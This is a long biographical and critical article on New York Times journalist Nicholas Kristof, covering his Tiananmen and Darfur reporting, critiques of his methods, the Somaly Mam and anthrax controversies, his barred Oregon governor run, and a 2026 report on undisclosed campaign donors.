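# Nicholas Kristof: from foreign correspondent to New York Times columnist writing on AI

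## How did Kristof become a foreign correspondent in Asia?

Nicholas Kristof (born 1959) is an American journalist who has spent nearly all of his career at The New York Times, first as a reporter and since 2001 as an opinion columnist. He has won two Pulitzer Prizes, one for reporting from China and one for columns largely about Darfur, in western Sudan. People who follow AI debates may know him for his columns on sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people, made with AI) and on the danger that AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

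Everything Kristof wrote from Asia as a Times correspondent in the 1980s and 1990s was for the news side of the paper, which has separate editors from the opinion side. News editors expect reporters to attribute their claims and keep their own views out of the story. Columnists work for the Opinion section, whose editor reports to the publisher. They can interview witnesses and check documents as reporters do, but they may also tell readers what ought to be done. Kristof's columns express only his own views, unlike editorials, which give the view of the paper's editorial board.

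### From Yamhill to the Times

Kristof grew up on a sheep and cherry farm near Yamhill, Oregon, where his parents, both professors, commuted to Portland State University. Most of the story of his training comes from his own account on *Roads Less Travelled*, a podcast from Rhodes House, the Oxford home of the Rhodes Scholarships. In eighth grade, schoolmates made him editor of a new school newspaper at a meeting he had skipped. His first campaign was against a rule that kept girls from wearing blue jeans.

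At Harvard he studied government, wrote for the student daily, The Harvard Crimson, and finished in three years. He then studied law at Magdalen College, Oxford, as a Rhodes Scholar and took first-class honours. His vacation trips mattered at least as much to his career as his law studies. On the first, he went to Poland to write about the Solidarity labour movement and was in Krakow when the communist government declared martial law. Most foreign reporters were in Warsaw with their phone and telex lines cut. Kristof found travellers leaving the country who could get his stories out, and The Washington Post ran them at the top of its front page for several days. He later travelled across West Africa and through India and Pakistan with his contract and tort textbooks in his backpack.

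By his second spring at Oxford, Kristof had to choose between a year at Harvard Law School, which would have let him qualify as an American lawyer, and a free place to study Arabic at the American University in Cairo. He went to Cairo for 1983–84, and he dates his decision to become a journalist to that choice. He had expected the Washington Post to hire him afterwards, but it never did. He was on his way to Tunisia to freelance when a friend in New York told him that the Times's business editor had openings. According to his account, recorded by Rhodes House, the interview was mostly about Britain and books, and the editor never asked about economics. The Times hired him as an economics reporter in 1984.

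He spent about a year in New York and another in Los Angeles, where he met Sheryl WuDunn, then an intern at The Wall Street Journal, whom he married in 1988. After his year in Los Angeles, the Times opened a Hong Kong bureau and made him its chief, then paid for a year of Chinese lessons before sending him to Beijing in the autumn of 1988. Biographies commonly date the Hong Kong posting to 1987–88, but that is probably a year late. The CV in the World Economic Forum's *Nicholas D. Kristof* places him at a language school in Taipei in 1987–88, which fits his own account of the sequence. It is more certain that he was Beijing bureau chief from 1988 to 1993 and Tokyo bureau chief from 1995 to 1999.

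### Beijing in the spring of 1989

The couple arrived during an unusually open period and made friends among reformers in the Communist Party. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Nicholas D. Kristof*, Kristof recalls driving a senior adviser to his next appointment, which was inside Zhongnanhai, the walled compound of China's leaders. WuDunn joined the Times bureau as a reporter in 1989.

The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Nicholas D. Kristof and Sheryl WuDunn* has the full text of their prizewinning articles. The first, from 17 April, reports that people who had once displayed small bottles to support Deng Xiaoping, the senior leader, were now smashing them, or at least talking about it. Deng's given name sounds like the Chinese for "small bottle". China had no opinion polls, so Kristof used the bottles as a crude measure of public opinion, and listed the reasons people gave for their anger: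 inflation, corruption, Deng's age and his children's business dealings. Mourners had already gathered in Tiananmen Square, in the centre of the capital, after the death on 15 April of Hu Yaobang, a reformist whom the party had ousted as its leader.

As the mourning grew into a mass movement for democracy, WuDunn reported on the people in the streets. On 17 May she watched a schoolteacher put a week's wages, about five dollars, into a student collection box, while students with ropes kept one lane clear for ambulances carrying fainting hunger strikers. Kristof covered the army and the struggle inside the party. On 20 May, after the government declared martial law, he reported that huge crowds had stopped or turned back troops on at least five main roads, but warned that the soldiers had not tried very hard and that a serious attempt with tear gas would almost certainly get through. His accounts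 of the leadership's quarrels relied on officials he did not name, so readers could not check them, but naming the officials could have sent them to prison.

At about ten in the evening on 3 June, callers began telling Kristof that troops were advancing and shooting. Barricades closed the roads to cars, so he cycled to the square, where he arrived as the soldiers did and left his bicycle under the portrait of Mao. The soldiers fired on the crowd he was in. In his account to the Academy of Achievement, the crowd fell back, grew angry, edged forward and threw stones, and the soldiers fired again. He tried to keep other people between himself and the guns until he noticed that he was a few inches taller than those in front. During lulls, rickshaw drivers pedalled towards the troops to collect the dead and wounded. He then went to a hospital to question doctors and got home at least an hour late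 because he had forgotten that Saturday deadlines came early. WuDunn was at home, within earshot of the gunfire, writing her own article about residents who had surrounded a convoy of some 45 army trucks and begged the soldiers not to shoot.

Kristof and WuDunn's *The Army Clears Tiananmen Square* (1989) reprints, slightly abridged, the reports they filed that night. In his report, Kristof separated what he saw from what witnesses told him and what he could not find out. He saw five people killed by gunfire on the east side of the square. Witnesses described about 25 more shot dead nearby and at least six run over by armoured vehicles. He reported that many of the dead had been throwing bricks, while others had only been watching. A second article that day, on the protesters' own violence, called the fighting "an unequal competition".

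### How many people died

Kristof's first count, "at least 68" bodies, came from three hospitals that reported 13, 17 and more than 38 deaths. Four more hospitals admitted to having bodies but would not say how many, and students spoke of at least 500 dead. A day later he wrote that at least 300 people had died. Student organisers were claiming 2,600 dead among students alone, and several doctors estimated at least 2,000 in all. He printed both figures but warned that some such estimates were based mainly on hatred of the government and looked too high. Decades later, he recalled to LAist how protesters' reports had distorted the number killed.

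On 21 June he published an estimate that 400 to 800 civilians and about a dozen soldiers and policemen had been killed, and he has kept to it since. He explained part of his reasoning in Kristof and Gwertzman's *Kristof* (2004), an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Most of the wounded reached hospitals, and doctors around the city indicated that there were a few thousand, certainly fewer than 10,000. Shootings of this kind usually wound five to ten people for every one they kill, so 4,000 wounded would mean 400 to 800 dead. The US State Department was suggesting 3,000 deaths, which would have meant 15,000 to 30,000 wounded, and nobody had found that many.

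The method is sensible, but the estimate depends heavily on the ratio of wounded to dead. Records from eleven Beijing hospitals, compiled soon afterwards, list at least 478 dead and 920 wounded, or roughly two wounded for each death. The records are incomplete, and their death count falls inside his range. But if two to one was closer to the true ratio across the city, a few thousand wounded would imply well over a thousand dead. Bodies that never reached a hospital would also raise the total, and Kristof had written on 5 June that the army probably held many. *Western Analysts Seek Evidence*, published in the Los Angeles Times the same month, reported that no analyst could document the early reports of 3,000 dead, though many still believed that at least 1,000 civilians had died. The Chinese leadership put the death toll at 200, including soldiers.

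He also disputed where the killing happened. In a long reconstruction on 12 November he wrote that there was "no massacre in Tiananmen Square", though there was "plenty of killing elsewhere". The first phrase could mislead on its own, because his June dispatch had people dying on the square's east side. In 2004 he wrote more carefully that there was no massacre in the middle of the square. The several thousand students still camped there had left peacefully before dawn. The November article also describes soldiers on other streets shooting at medical workers and fatally shooting an acquaintance of Kristof's in the back as he cycled to work.

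Kristof and his wife shared the 1990 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, becoming the first married couple to win a Pulitzer for journalism. The citation commends their "knowledgeable reporting from China" on the popular push for democracy and the crackdown that ended it. The feature that reprints their June articles counts 131 stories by the pair in May and June, and quotes the jury's verdict, "They got it right." The chair of the five-member jury, Thomas L. Friedman, was a fellow Times correspondent, but a separate jury at the Overseas Press Club of America came to a similar view. The club's *The Hal Boyle Award 1989 (shared)* praises the couple for conveying both the events in the square and the hidden manoeuvres of the leadership.

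Kristof has said that the prize made them feel guilty, because Chinese people who had helped them were in prison. One was Liu Xiang, a student who had once signed them in to his university. He escaped from prison and asked them to get him out of the country. They helped him, although helping a fugitive broke Chinese law and could have gotten the bureau closed. They also suspected a trap, and could not consult their editors because their phones were tapped. Liu reached Hong Kong, and Kristof flew there the next day to help him get to the United States. Kristof told the Academy of Achievement that this was "enormously unprofessional and yet absolutely the right thing to do". He also gave up a story about Chinese missile sales to Pakistan because he thought publishing it might get his source, a man with a small son, executed.

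### Deaths that nobody was covering

Kristof and WuDunn wrote about these years in *China Wakes* (1994). For him, the rickshaw drivers remained an answer to the claim that poor and uneducated people are not ready for democracy. But the discovery that most changed what he looked for came after Tiananmen, when the couple learned that roughly 39,000 girls were dying in China each year because they did not get the same food and medical care as boys. That is about 750 a week, close to his highest estimate of the civilians killed in the crackdown, yet they could find no coverage of these deaths. Neglect within families is less likely to make the news than a massacre because it doesn't happen on one day or in one place. He has traced *Half the Sky*, the couple's later book on women's rights, to this finding.

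Kristof based his Tiananmen estimate on information from morgues and doctors and on what he saw himself. Figures for deaths from unequal care, such as the 39,000, generally come from comparing the death rates of girls and boys, so the individual deaths can't be identified. Still, comparing the two numbers taught him to ask how many people a problem kills as well as how dramatic it looks, and he kept using that test.

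He applied that test in Tokyo, where he covered the sect Aum Shinrikyo after its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the subway, and in his reporting from elsewhere in Asia. In January 1997 the Times published the article he calls his most consequential, "For Third World, Water Is Still a Deadly Drink". It described how dirty water and bad sanitation in poor countries spread diarrhoea, which people in rich countries regard as a nuisance but which was then killing millions of people a year, most of them small children.

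Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has confirmed the main part of Kristof's account, that he and Melinda Gates read the article and passed it to his father, who helped run their giving, with a note suggesting that they might be able to do something about it. The timing also fits, since the couple's first very large gift for global health, $100 million for children's vaccines, came at the end of 1998. But the family was giving money away before 1997, and Gates has also credited a 1993 World Bank report on health with making him aware of the problem. The article seems to have been one of several causes of the Gates Foundation's health work.

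### The defence of sweatshops

Kristof and WuDunn's second book, *Thunder from the East* (2000), drew on their years across the region. In it they made their most disputed argument of this period, defending sweatshops (factories with low pay and harsh conditions) as a stage that poor countries may need to pass through.

They argue that a gruelling factory job in a very poor country may still pay better than anything else on offer, so comparing it with American working conditions doesn't help the worker. They also note that Taiwan and South Korea accepted sweatshops and went on to have low infant mortality and good schooling, while India largely resisted them and had higher infant mortality. They conclude that boycotts of sweatshop goods by Western students may close the plants that poor people most need, and that consumers who want to help should "buy more from sweatshops, not less". But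 they acknowledge the abuses, describing managers who house workers in firetraps, demand sexual favours and sack anyone who tries to organise a union, and they accept that agitation for better safety can help.

The main objection is that this argument sets up a false choice. Many labour campaigners want the factories to stay open, but with unlocked fire exits and the right to form a union. Even if a bad job is better than none, it does not follow that the job has to be that bad, and fire hazards do not help workers learn skills. The comparison between countries is also weak, because Taiwan and South Korea also redistributed farmland, expanded schooling and gave their industries heavy state support, any of which could explain much of the difference from India. The argument is strongest against a boycott that would close a plant and leave its workers with something worse. It is much weaker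 against campaigns for particular improvements, unless the cost of those improvements would drive buyers to another country, which depends on the factory and on what the campaigners demand.

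## What did he do with his opinion column from 2001 to 2021?

After Tokyo, Kristof covered George W. Bush's presidential campaign and helped run the Times's Sunday editions before starting his column in 2001. In 2002 and early 2003 he argued against invading Iraq, mainly because he thought the Bush administration had not planned for what would follow Saddam Hussein. In May 2003 he asked whether the administration had manipulated the intelligence behind the war. But his reports from poor countries made him well known as a columnist, and most of them followed a similar plan.

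### How he builds a column

Kristof would travel to a place that other journalists neglected and open his column with one named person. Then he would give the scale of the problem, name the people responsible and tell readers what could be done. A good example is his column of 20 November 2005 from Tama, a village in Darfur. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint it among his winning work.

Kristof reached the area four weeks after the Janjaweed, a government-backed militia, had attacked the village of Tama. The survivors were too frightened to go back with him, so he went on without them and found pots and sandals strewn about and camels grazing between the huts. He opens the column by asking who killed Zahra Abdullah, aged two. Her mother, Fatima Omar Adam, told him that the attackers pulled the girl off her back and beat her to death, and other witnesses confirmed it. He reports that 37 people died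 in Tama and 12 were missing, and that the militia had destroyed hundreds of other villages in two years. He blames the militia, the Sudanese government that armed it, the rebels who were fighting each other instead of negotiating, and the outside world, including his readers.

He proposed remedies in a column nine days later. He wanted Congress to restore $50 million for African Union peacekeepers, and he wanted the United Nations to turn them into a larger force. He also called for a no-fly zone, sanctions, an envoy to negotiate through tribal sheikhs, and public statements about Darfur from the president. He suggested that readers write to Congress, citing the late senator Paul Simon's belief that 100 letters to each member would have changed the American response to the Rwandan genocide.

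Kristof starts with one person because he thinks readers care more about an individual than about a mass tragedy. Talking to The Creative Process, a podcast, about his memoir *Chasing Hope* (2024), he recalled that his Darfur columns seemed to disappear "without a ripple" while people in Manhattan were outraged about two hawks evicted from an apartment building. He found an explanation in the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic and Slovic, in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, argue that people respond strongly to one person in need but often ignore mass tragedies, because large numbers stir little emotion. At an event described by The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women, Kristof said that readers' interest drops as soon as a story has two people in it. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Chasing the news*, he advised health reporters to begin with an "n of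 1", a sample of one, and add the larger context afterwards.

Kristof was already writing this way before the hawks lost their nest in December 2004. In *Dare we call it genocide?* (June 2004), he wrote that a forecast of 320,000 deaths seemed like "one more boring statistic", and asked readers to listen to a young widow called Magboula Khattar and multiply her story by hundreds of thousands. So the research probably gave him reasons for a habit he already had. That research is also less settled than he suggests. In the best-known experiment, Slovic and two colleagues found that people gave more to one hungry girl than to an appeal based on statistics, but that adding the statistics to her story lowered donations again, which counts against the second half of Kristof's advice. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no such effect.

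### Darfur

Kristof first went to the Chad-Sudan border in March 2004, about a year after rebels in Darfur had taken up arms. In *Ethnic Cleansing, Again* (2004), he reported that Sudan's rulers had driven 700,000 people from their villages. Three days later, in *Will We Say 'Never Again' Yet Again?* (2004), he called it genocide against three tribes and put the killing at about 1,000 people a week. He was early to use the word "genocide", but Eric Reeves, an American academic who followed Sudan closely, had used it a month before in The Washington Post's *Unnoticed Genocide* (2004).

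Kristof made 11 trips to the region, some of them illegally. He paid drivers to sneak him in from Chad, and when he noticed that guards at checkpoints couldn't read English, he hung his frequent-flyer cards around his neck as if they were UN passes. The columns are emotional, but he checked what people told him. He interviewed more than a dozen other survivors from Khattar's village separately, and all confirmed her account. In February 2005 he published four photographs of the dead from a confidential African Union archive and quoted a document, apparently seized from a militia official, that called for emptying Darfur of African tribes. He warned readers that it could be a forgery but said the Sudan experts he had consulted thought it looked real.

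In 2006 he won the Pulitzer Prize for Commentary for "graphic, deeply reported columns" that, at personal risk, drew attention to genocide in Darfur and "gave voice to the voiceless" elsewhere. Five of the ten winning columns are about Darfur. American Journalism Review especially praised the amount of reporting in them. Reeves and others were already raising the alarm about Darfur, so a columnist in The Washington Times (2006) was too generous in crediting Kristof with alerting the nation and the world. But Kristof kept Darfur in front of a very large readership for years after most journalists had moved on.

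The results of the attention are harder to judge. In 2007 the UN Security Council authorised a joint force with the African Union, much as he had proposed. He had also urged the International Criminal Court to prosecute Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. When the court issued a warrant in March 2009, Bashir expelled 13 foreign aid groups that many Darfuris depended on. In *What to Do About Darfur*, Kristof (2009) admitted that he and the wider movement had failed to create the political will for change. Some of his other columns, such as his 2020 investigation of the pornography site Pornhub, had quicker results. He told Christianity Today (2025) that journalists can drive change, but "inconsistently, imperfectly".

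### Mamdani's objections

Mahmood Mamdani, a professor of government at Columbia University, criticized the Darfur columns in *The Politics of Naming* (2007) and his book *Saviors and Survivors* (2009). He argued that Kristof had reduced a civil war to a morality tale in which villains and victims never trade places. In Mamdani's account, the war grew out of drought, a struggle over land between nomads and farmers, and a contest for power in the capital, so ending it would require sharing land and power. He warned that readers who saw only evil Arabs and helpless Africans would call for a military rescue, which might make the killing worse.

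Mamdani overstates how little Kristof wrote about the insurgency. Kristof told readers in June 2004 that the government was trying to crush a rebellion, and in 2005 he repeatedly blamed the rebels for stalling peace talks. But his Pulitzer columns do not mention drought or land disputes, and they do not describe rebels attacking civilians, although a UN commission had reported in January 2005 that rebel forces might be guilty of war crimes.

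Mamdani also complained that Kristof's death tolls rose and fell without explanation, from a range of 70,000 to 220,000 in February 2005 to nearly 400,000 in May, and then to 300,000 a year later. This is only partly fair, because in February Kristof had called the numbers "fuzzy" and explained that the UN's 70,000 covered only deaths from non-violent causes over seven months. But 400,000 was probably too high. A later estimate in The Lancet put excess deaths for all of 2003 to 2008 at about 300,000, roughly four-fifths of them from disease.

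Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, the killings in Darfur were genocide only if the killers meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The UN commission found widespread attacks on civilians, but concluded that the government had mainly wanted to drive people from their homes to defeat the rebels. Kristof acknowledged in 2009 that legal scholars disagreed about this. He also pointed out that Mamdani had got the definition wrong by requiring an intent to eliminate an entire group. The International Criminal Court left genocide out of its first warrant for Bashir and added it in a second one in 2010, though a warrant needs much less proof than a conviction. Calling it genocide was defensible, but in 2004 and 2005 Kristof wrote as if it were an established fact.

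Kristof conceded that the conflict in Darfur was complex, writing that after ten visits he was only beginning to uncover its layers and that some rebels from the "victim" tribes had also committed atrocities. But he argued that every mass slaughter has its complexities, and that they do not change the central fact that a government was killing people because of the group they belonged to. The human rights scholar Howard-Hassmann (2007), in *Politics of Naming and Politics of Responsibility*, took a similar view, agreeing with Mamdani that the public did not understand the politics of Darfur but arguing that the decisions of African leaders have terrible consequences whatever outsiders call them. Kristof was careless about Mamdani himself, suggesting that he might have seen Darfur only on propaganda tours. Mamdani replied in The New York Review of Books that he had gone as an African Union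 consultant, to run the kind of civil-society meetings that Kristof was recommending.

Mamdani's best point may be about Congo, where war had killed some four million people since 1998, many times the toll in Darfur. When a woman at Cornell University asked Kristof why he always harped on Darfur, he answered in his column that people respond to human evil as well as to suffering, so stopping genocide should come before saving lives from AIDS or malaria. That position is coherent, but it doesn't fit the test he had brought back from China, which was to ask how many people a problem kills. He had used that test in January 2005, when he told readers that malaria killed more people every month than the Indian Ocean tsunami had.

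### The "white savior" criticism

Other critics say that Kristof casts Westerners as the rescuers of poor people who could speak and act for themselves. In 2012 the writer Teju Cole named him as part of what Cole called the "White-Savior Industrial Complex", and argued that he responded to suffering without looking at the politics behind it, including American policy. The scholar Leslie Barnes argues in *Live-Tweeting and Distant Suffering* (2020) that Kristof helped decide how the world understands sex trafficking, including whom it involves and what people should do about it.

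Kristof has admitted to part of this. In 2010 he told readers that he often used an American or other foreigner as a "bridge character", because many people turn the page as soon as they see a column is about central Africa. Two years later he said he understood why many Africans disliked the idea of Americans coming to the rescue, but was even more uncomfortable with the idea that white Americans should stay out of a disaster because the victims had a different skin colour. That doesn't really answer Cole, who wanted Americans to consult the people they meant to help and had not asked them to stop caring.

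The columns are mixed. One of the Pulitzer-winning columns is about Mamitu Gashe, an Ethiopian villager who never went to school as a child and became one of the world's most experienced surgeons in repairing fistulas, internal injuries from childbirth that leave women incontinent. She is the hero, but near the end Kristof credits the Australian couple who "gave Ms. Mamitu a break".

### *Half the Sky*

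Women like Gashe became his best-known subject. In March 2005 he wrote that the brutality facing women and girls in poor countries would be the central moral challenge of the century, and he and WuDunn based *Half the Sky* (2009) on that claim. The book covers forced prostitution, sexual violence and deaths in childbirth, mostly through the lives of individual women. It argues for remedies such as girls' schooling and small loans, and ends with ways readers can help. It was a number-one bestseller, and a documentary followed in 2012.

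In 2004, Kristof wrote about Mukhtaran Bibi, whom a village council in Pakistan had sentenced to be gang-raped. She had testified against her attackers and used her compensation to open two schools. Readers responded by sending 1,300 donations worth $133,000. The same year, in Cambodia, he bought two teenagers out of brothels for $150 and $203 and took them back to their families. He later reported that one of them had returned to her brothel because she was addicted to methamphetamine.

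### Somaly Mam

In Cambodia he also met Somaly Mam, who said she had been sold into a brothel as a girl and had since rescued thousands of others. Kristof called her a hero, wrote the foreword to the American edition of her memoir, and live-tweeted a brothel raid he joined with her in 2011. In a 2009 column he wrote about Long Pross, a young woman in Mam's care who said a pimp had gouged out her eye.

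Newsweek's *Somaly Mam* (2014) contradicted much of this. A surgeon said he had operated on Pross's eye when she was 13 because of a tumour, and her medical records included photographs taken before and after the operation. Another woman confessed that Mam had coached her to pose as a trafficking victim on French television. People from Mam's village remembered her living with her parents and going to school there until 1987. Mam resigned from her foundation within days of the report. In Marie Claire's *Somaly Mam's Story*, she said she had not lied, and Pross also stood by her account.

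Salon (2014) traced many of Mam's honours to her friendship with Kristof. He surely added to her fame, but his first column about her, in 2008, came after two of the three awards Salon lists, from Glamour in 2006 and the State Department in 2007.

Kristof first responded to Newsweek's case against Somaly Mam with a three-paragraph blog post. Readers complained, and Margaret Sullivan, the Times's public editor (its in-house critic), wrote that he could have gone further. The paper added editors' notes to two of his columns, and on 7 June he published a full account, described in iMediaEthics' *How NYT Handled Stories about Discredited Source, Somaly Mam & Long Pross*. He wrote that he had found nothing definitive, but that Newsweek had a strong case and he wished he had never written about Mam. He had interviewed Mam and Pross at length, visited places from their past with them, and talked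 to aid workers, doctors and brothel owners.

That is more checking than many reporters do, but in Pross's case the hospital that treated her had the decisive evidence. Kristof told Sullivan that ages, names and histories are hard to verify in the developing world. They are, which is a reason to be cautious about a method that relies so much on one person's story. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Somaly Mam, Nick Kristof, and journalism's hero problem* (2014), the journalist Karen Coates argued that reporters should give the facts and let readers decide who is a hero. Kristof told her he was "a bit conflicted", because other people he had championed, such as the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, had only "shone brighter over time".

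### The anthrax columns

Kristof's other serious failure came early in his time as a columnist and concerned a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people. Kristof wrote five columns in 2002 that criticised the FBI's investigation as "lethargic" and "lackadaisical", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Fourth Circuit Throws Out Hatfill Libel Claim Against The New York Times* (2008). In them he set out suspicions about a "Mr. Z". Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, then publicly identified himself as Mr. Z and said he was innocent. Kristof named him in August, reminded readers to presume his innocence, and called on the FBI to arrest or clear him.

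Nobody ever charged Hatfill. He sued the Times and Kristof for libel in 2004, but dropped Kristof from the case because the Virginia court had no jurisdiction over him. A judge dismissed the suit that year, an appeals court revived it in 2005, and Judge Claude Hilton threw it out again in 2007. The appeals court upheld Hilton's ruling in July 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

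The Times won without having to show that Kristof was right. Under American law, public figures who sue for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the writer knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The judges decided that Hatfill was a public figure because he had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism, and they found substantial evidence that Kristof believed Hatfill was the prime suspect. Hatfill's lawyer, Thomas Connolly, objected that if Hatfill was a public figure, "then so are we all", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Scientist in Anthrax Case Is Deemed Public Figure, a Victory for Times*.

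By August 2008 the government had cleared Hatfill and named another Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Kristof apologised in his column on 28 August. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes him as saying that he had no legal obligation to Hatfill but felt a moral one "to express regret for any added distress from my columns". He still thought he had been right to prod the FBI and urge closer scrutiny of Fort Detrick, the Army laboratory where Ivins worked. That defence has some merit, but he could have pressed the FBI just as hard without laying out a case against one man.

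He took a similar risk in columns between 2010 and 2018, when he argued that the police had framed Kevin Cooper, a Black man on death row in California for four murders, and pointed to another man as the likely killer. The last column helped persuade the state's governor to order new DNA tests, which were inconclusive. In 2023, lawyers appointed by the next governor to review the case reported that the evidence of Cooper's guilt was conclusive.

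## Why was he barred from running for governor, and how did he return to the Times?

Kristof left the Times in October 2021, after 37 years, and announced on 27 October that he would run for governor of Oregon as a Democrat. He admitted he might be "an idiot to leave", but said the suffering of old friends at home had convinced him to try to fix problems as well as expose them. He and WuDunn had written about those friends in *Tightrope* (2020), their book on working-class America. About a quarter of the children who rode his school bus in Yamhill had died, many from drugs, alcohol or suicide.

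His platform drew on the book. He promised to act on homelessness and the shortage of affordable housing, to expand treatment for addiction and mental illness, and to improve early education and job training. He had never held office and presented that as an advantage, arguing that career politicians had let these problems grow.

Kristof was barred from running before voters could consider his candidacy. Oregon's constitution requires a governor to have been "a resident within this State" for the three years before the election. For the November 2022 election, he needed to have lived in Oregon since November 2019, but he had voted in New York in 2020.

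### Two homes

He filed his candidacy on 20 December 2021. The next day the state's Elections Division, which had noticed that he had voted in New York, asked him for more information. He replied with an affidavit, declarations from two friends, a legal argument, and extracts from articles and interviews in which he had called Oregon home. The Oregon Supreme Court's *State ex rel Kristof v. Fagan* (2022) describes this evidence in detail.

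Kristof had long-standing, substantial ties to Oregon. He moved to the state at 12 and stayed registered to vote there through his years in Asia. He bought 150 acres in Yamhill County in 1993 and later a property about twice that size. In 1994 he built an addition to his parents' farm with bedrooms for his own family. From 1984 he spent part of every summer there except in 1989, the year of the Tiananmen crackdown, and he became the farm's main manager when his father died in 2010. He was in Oregon more often in 2018 and 2019, doing interviews for a book on Yamhill County and converting the farm from cherries to cider apples and wine grapes. He leased the farm from his mother, formed an Oregon company with WuDunn in August 2019 and hired three employees.

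But in 1999 he had also bought a house in Scarsdale, a New York City suburb, and his children went to public school there for all but one year. From 2000 he paid New York income tax, held a New York driver's licence and was registered to vote there. He also began filing Oregon tax returns for 2019, but did not tell the officials whether he had filed as a resident. Most awkwardly for his case, he cast a New York ballot in the 2020 general election while he was in Oregon. He did not register to vote in Oregon until that December.

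On 6 January 2022 the Elections Division told Kristof that he did not qualify. It gave most weight to his voting record, because "voting is the center of engaged citizenship", and concluded that he had lived in New York until at least December 2020. Shemia Fagan, the secretary of state and a fellow Democrat, defended the decision. Kristof went to the state Supreme Court the next day. Fagan agreed that the court should decide the case, because counties needed the final list of candidates by 17 March.

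### What the court decided

The two sides disagreed first about the word "resident". Fagan argued that it meant someone with a domicile in Oregon, the legal term for a fixed home where a person intends to stay permanently or indefinitely. A person can have only one domicile, even if they own several houses. Kristof's lawyers, Isaak, Johnson and Carp (2022), argued in *Relator Nicholas Kristof’s Opening Brief* for a looser meaning. They said that a resident was anyone who intended to be at home in Oregon and acted on that intention, so Kristof could be a resident of two states at once. According to OPB (2022), the state's public broadcaster, they also argued that the framers had wanted to exclude people who did not know Oregon, and that Kristof knew it well.

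The records of the 1857 constitutional convention give that last argument some support. One delegate asked why Oregonians should elect a man "who had only just arrived amongst us". But another complained about strangers who married Oregon girls while still having wives in other states. The justices took this remark as a sign that delegates also wanted to keep out people who had some connection to Oregon but a stronger one elsewhere.

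The justices relied more on how lawyers of the period used the word. Dictionaries supported both readings, but nineteenth-century courts almost always took "resident" to mean domicile in rules about voting and holding office. Oregon's legislature took a similar approach in an 1872 law, under which people who went to another state and voted there lost their Oregon residence. On 17 February 2022 the court unanimously adopted Fagan's definition.

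Kristof could still have qualified if he had never given up his Oregon domicile or had regained it by November 2019. A long absence alone would not have disqualified him, since the court had once held that a man kept his Oregon domicile through more than a decade in California. But the evidence about Kristof's intentions counted against him, especially his two decades of voting in New York. His lawyers had called voter registration a "ministerial act", or mere paperwork. The justices disagreed, because people who choose where to register are choosing which community's elections they want a say in. They accepted that his extra work on the farm in 2018 and 2019 helped his case somewhat. But he had not told officials how much time he spent in Oregon in those years, and the book that had brought him there was a temporary project.

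Zelinsky, a law professor writing on the Election Law Blog, had already pointed out that New York law also defines residence for voting as domicile. So by voting there in 2020, Kristof was in effect claiming New York as his one permanent home.

The Oregon Supreme Court agreed with Fagan about what "resident" means, but it decided less about the facts of Kristof's life than Columbia Gorge News implied when it reported that the court had found her right to keep him off the ballot. Kristof had asked for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official do something the law clearly requires. The court's *Media Release* (2022) explains that the justices therefore did not weigh the evidence themselves. They asked only whether it compelled Fagan to accept him, and held that it did not. Another secretary of state might have let him run on the same evidence.

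The court also left open his claim that the three-year rule violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because deciding it would have required facts that neither side had yet gathered. The justices noted that he could still bring the claim in another court. No one disputed that he was living in Oregon by 2022. He could have argued the facts more fully in a county court, but he expected any appeal to run past the March deadline. Asking for mandamus was quicker, but he had to show that the evidence required Fagan to find him eligible. He ended his campaign after the ruling.

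### Back at the Times

The Times announced on 1 August 2022 that Kristof would return as a columnist, and his first new column appeared on 16 November. He had taken campaign money from people he was likely to write about. When Rolling Stone asked about this, the Times promised that he would avoid writing about his financial supporters or disclose the connection.

In June 2026 Semafor, a news site that covers the media, reported that he had done neither in at least a dozen cases. The largest donors involved were Bill and Melinda French Gates, who together had given his campaign $100,000. Between 2022 and 2025 Kristof praised Bill Gates's plan to fight hunger and cited statistics from the Gates Foundation without mentioning the donations. He also quoted the head of the consulting firm McKinsey, who with his wife had given $5,000, and the political scientist Joseph Nye, who had given $1,000.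 A column on North Korea mentioned Deborah Fikes, a member of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had given $10,000.

Kristof also recommended charities whose leaders had donated to his campaign. Larry Gilson, the founder of Focusing Philanthropy, gave $25,000, and Kristof featured the charity in his holiday giving guides in 2023, 2024 and 2025. He also recommended Vision to Learn, whose director had given $2,500. Vision to Learn had received $100,000 from a political committee set up to distribute his leftover campaign money.

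Patrick Lee Plaisance, a professor of ethics at Penn State, told Semafor that he saw no real conflict of interest in quoting a donor years after the campaign ended. Many of the people involved were prominent experts, and there was no sign that any of them had paid for coverage. Plaisance's view seems right about Nye, who gave $1,000 but was also quoted by plenty of columnists who received no money from him. It is less convincing about the giving guides, in which Kristof recommended charities to readers deciding where to donate. Gilson said his charity had worked with Kristof since 2014, long before the campaign, which makes a favour in return for the donation less likely. But the Times had promised disclosure whether or not anyone suspected a favour, and a sentence in each column would have been enough.

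Charlie Stadtlander, a Times spokesman, conceded that the donations "should have been made more clear to readers" and said Opinion editors were reviewing the articles. The Jewish Chronicle's *NYT probes Israeli ‘rape dog’ claim author Nicholas Kristof* (2026) reported on 18 June that the review was under way, but its outcome is unclear.

Semafor does not give the subjects of the two columns that quoted Nye, but none of the others it describes is about AI. Gates is the donor with the most obvious stake in AI, through Microsoft. The mentions of him that did not disclose his donation concerned hunger, his foundation's statistics, gene editing and an author he had recommended.

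### The column on Palestinian detainees

A source told Semafor about the missing disclosures after Kristof published the most disputed column of his career, "The Silence That Meets the Rape of Palestinians", on 11 May 2026. In it, Kristof argued that people should condemn rape whatever they think of the Middle East conflict, and that the world had paid far less attention when the victims were Palestinian.

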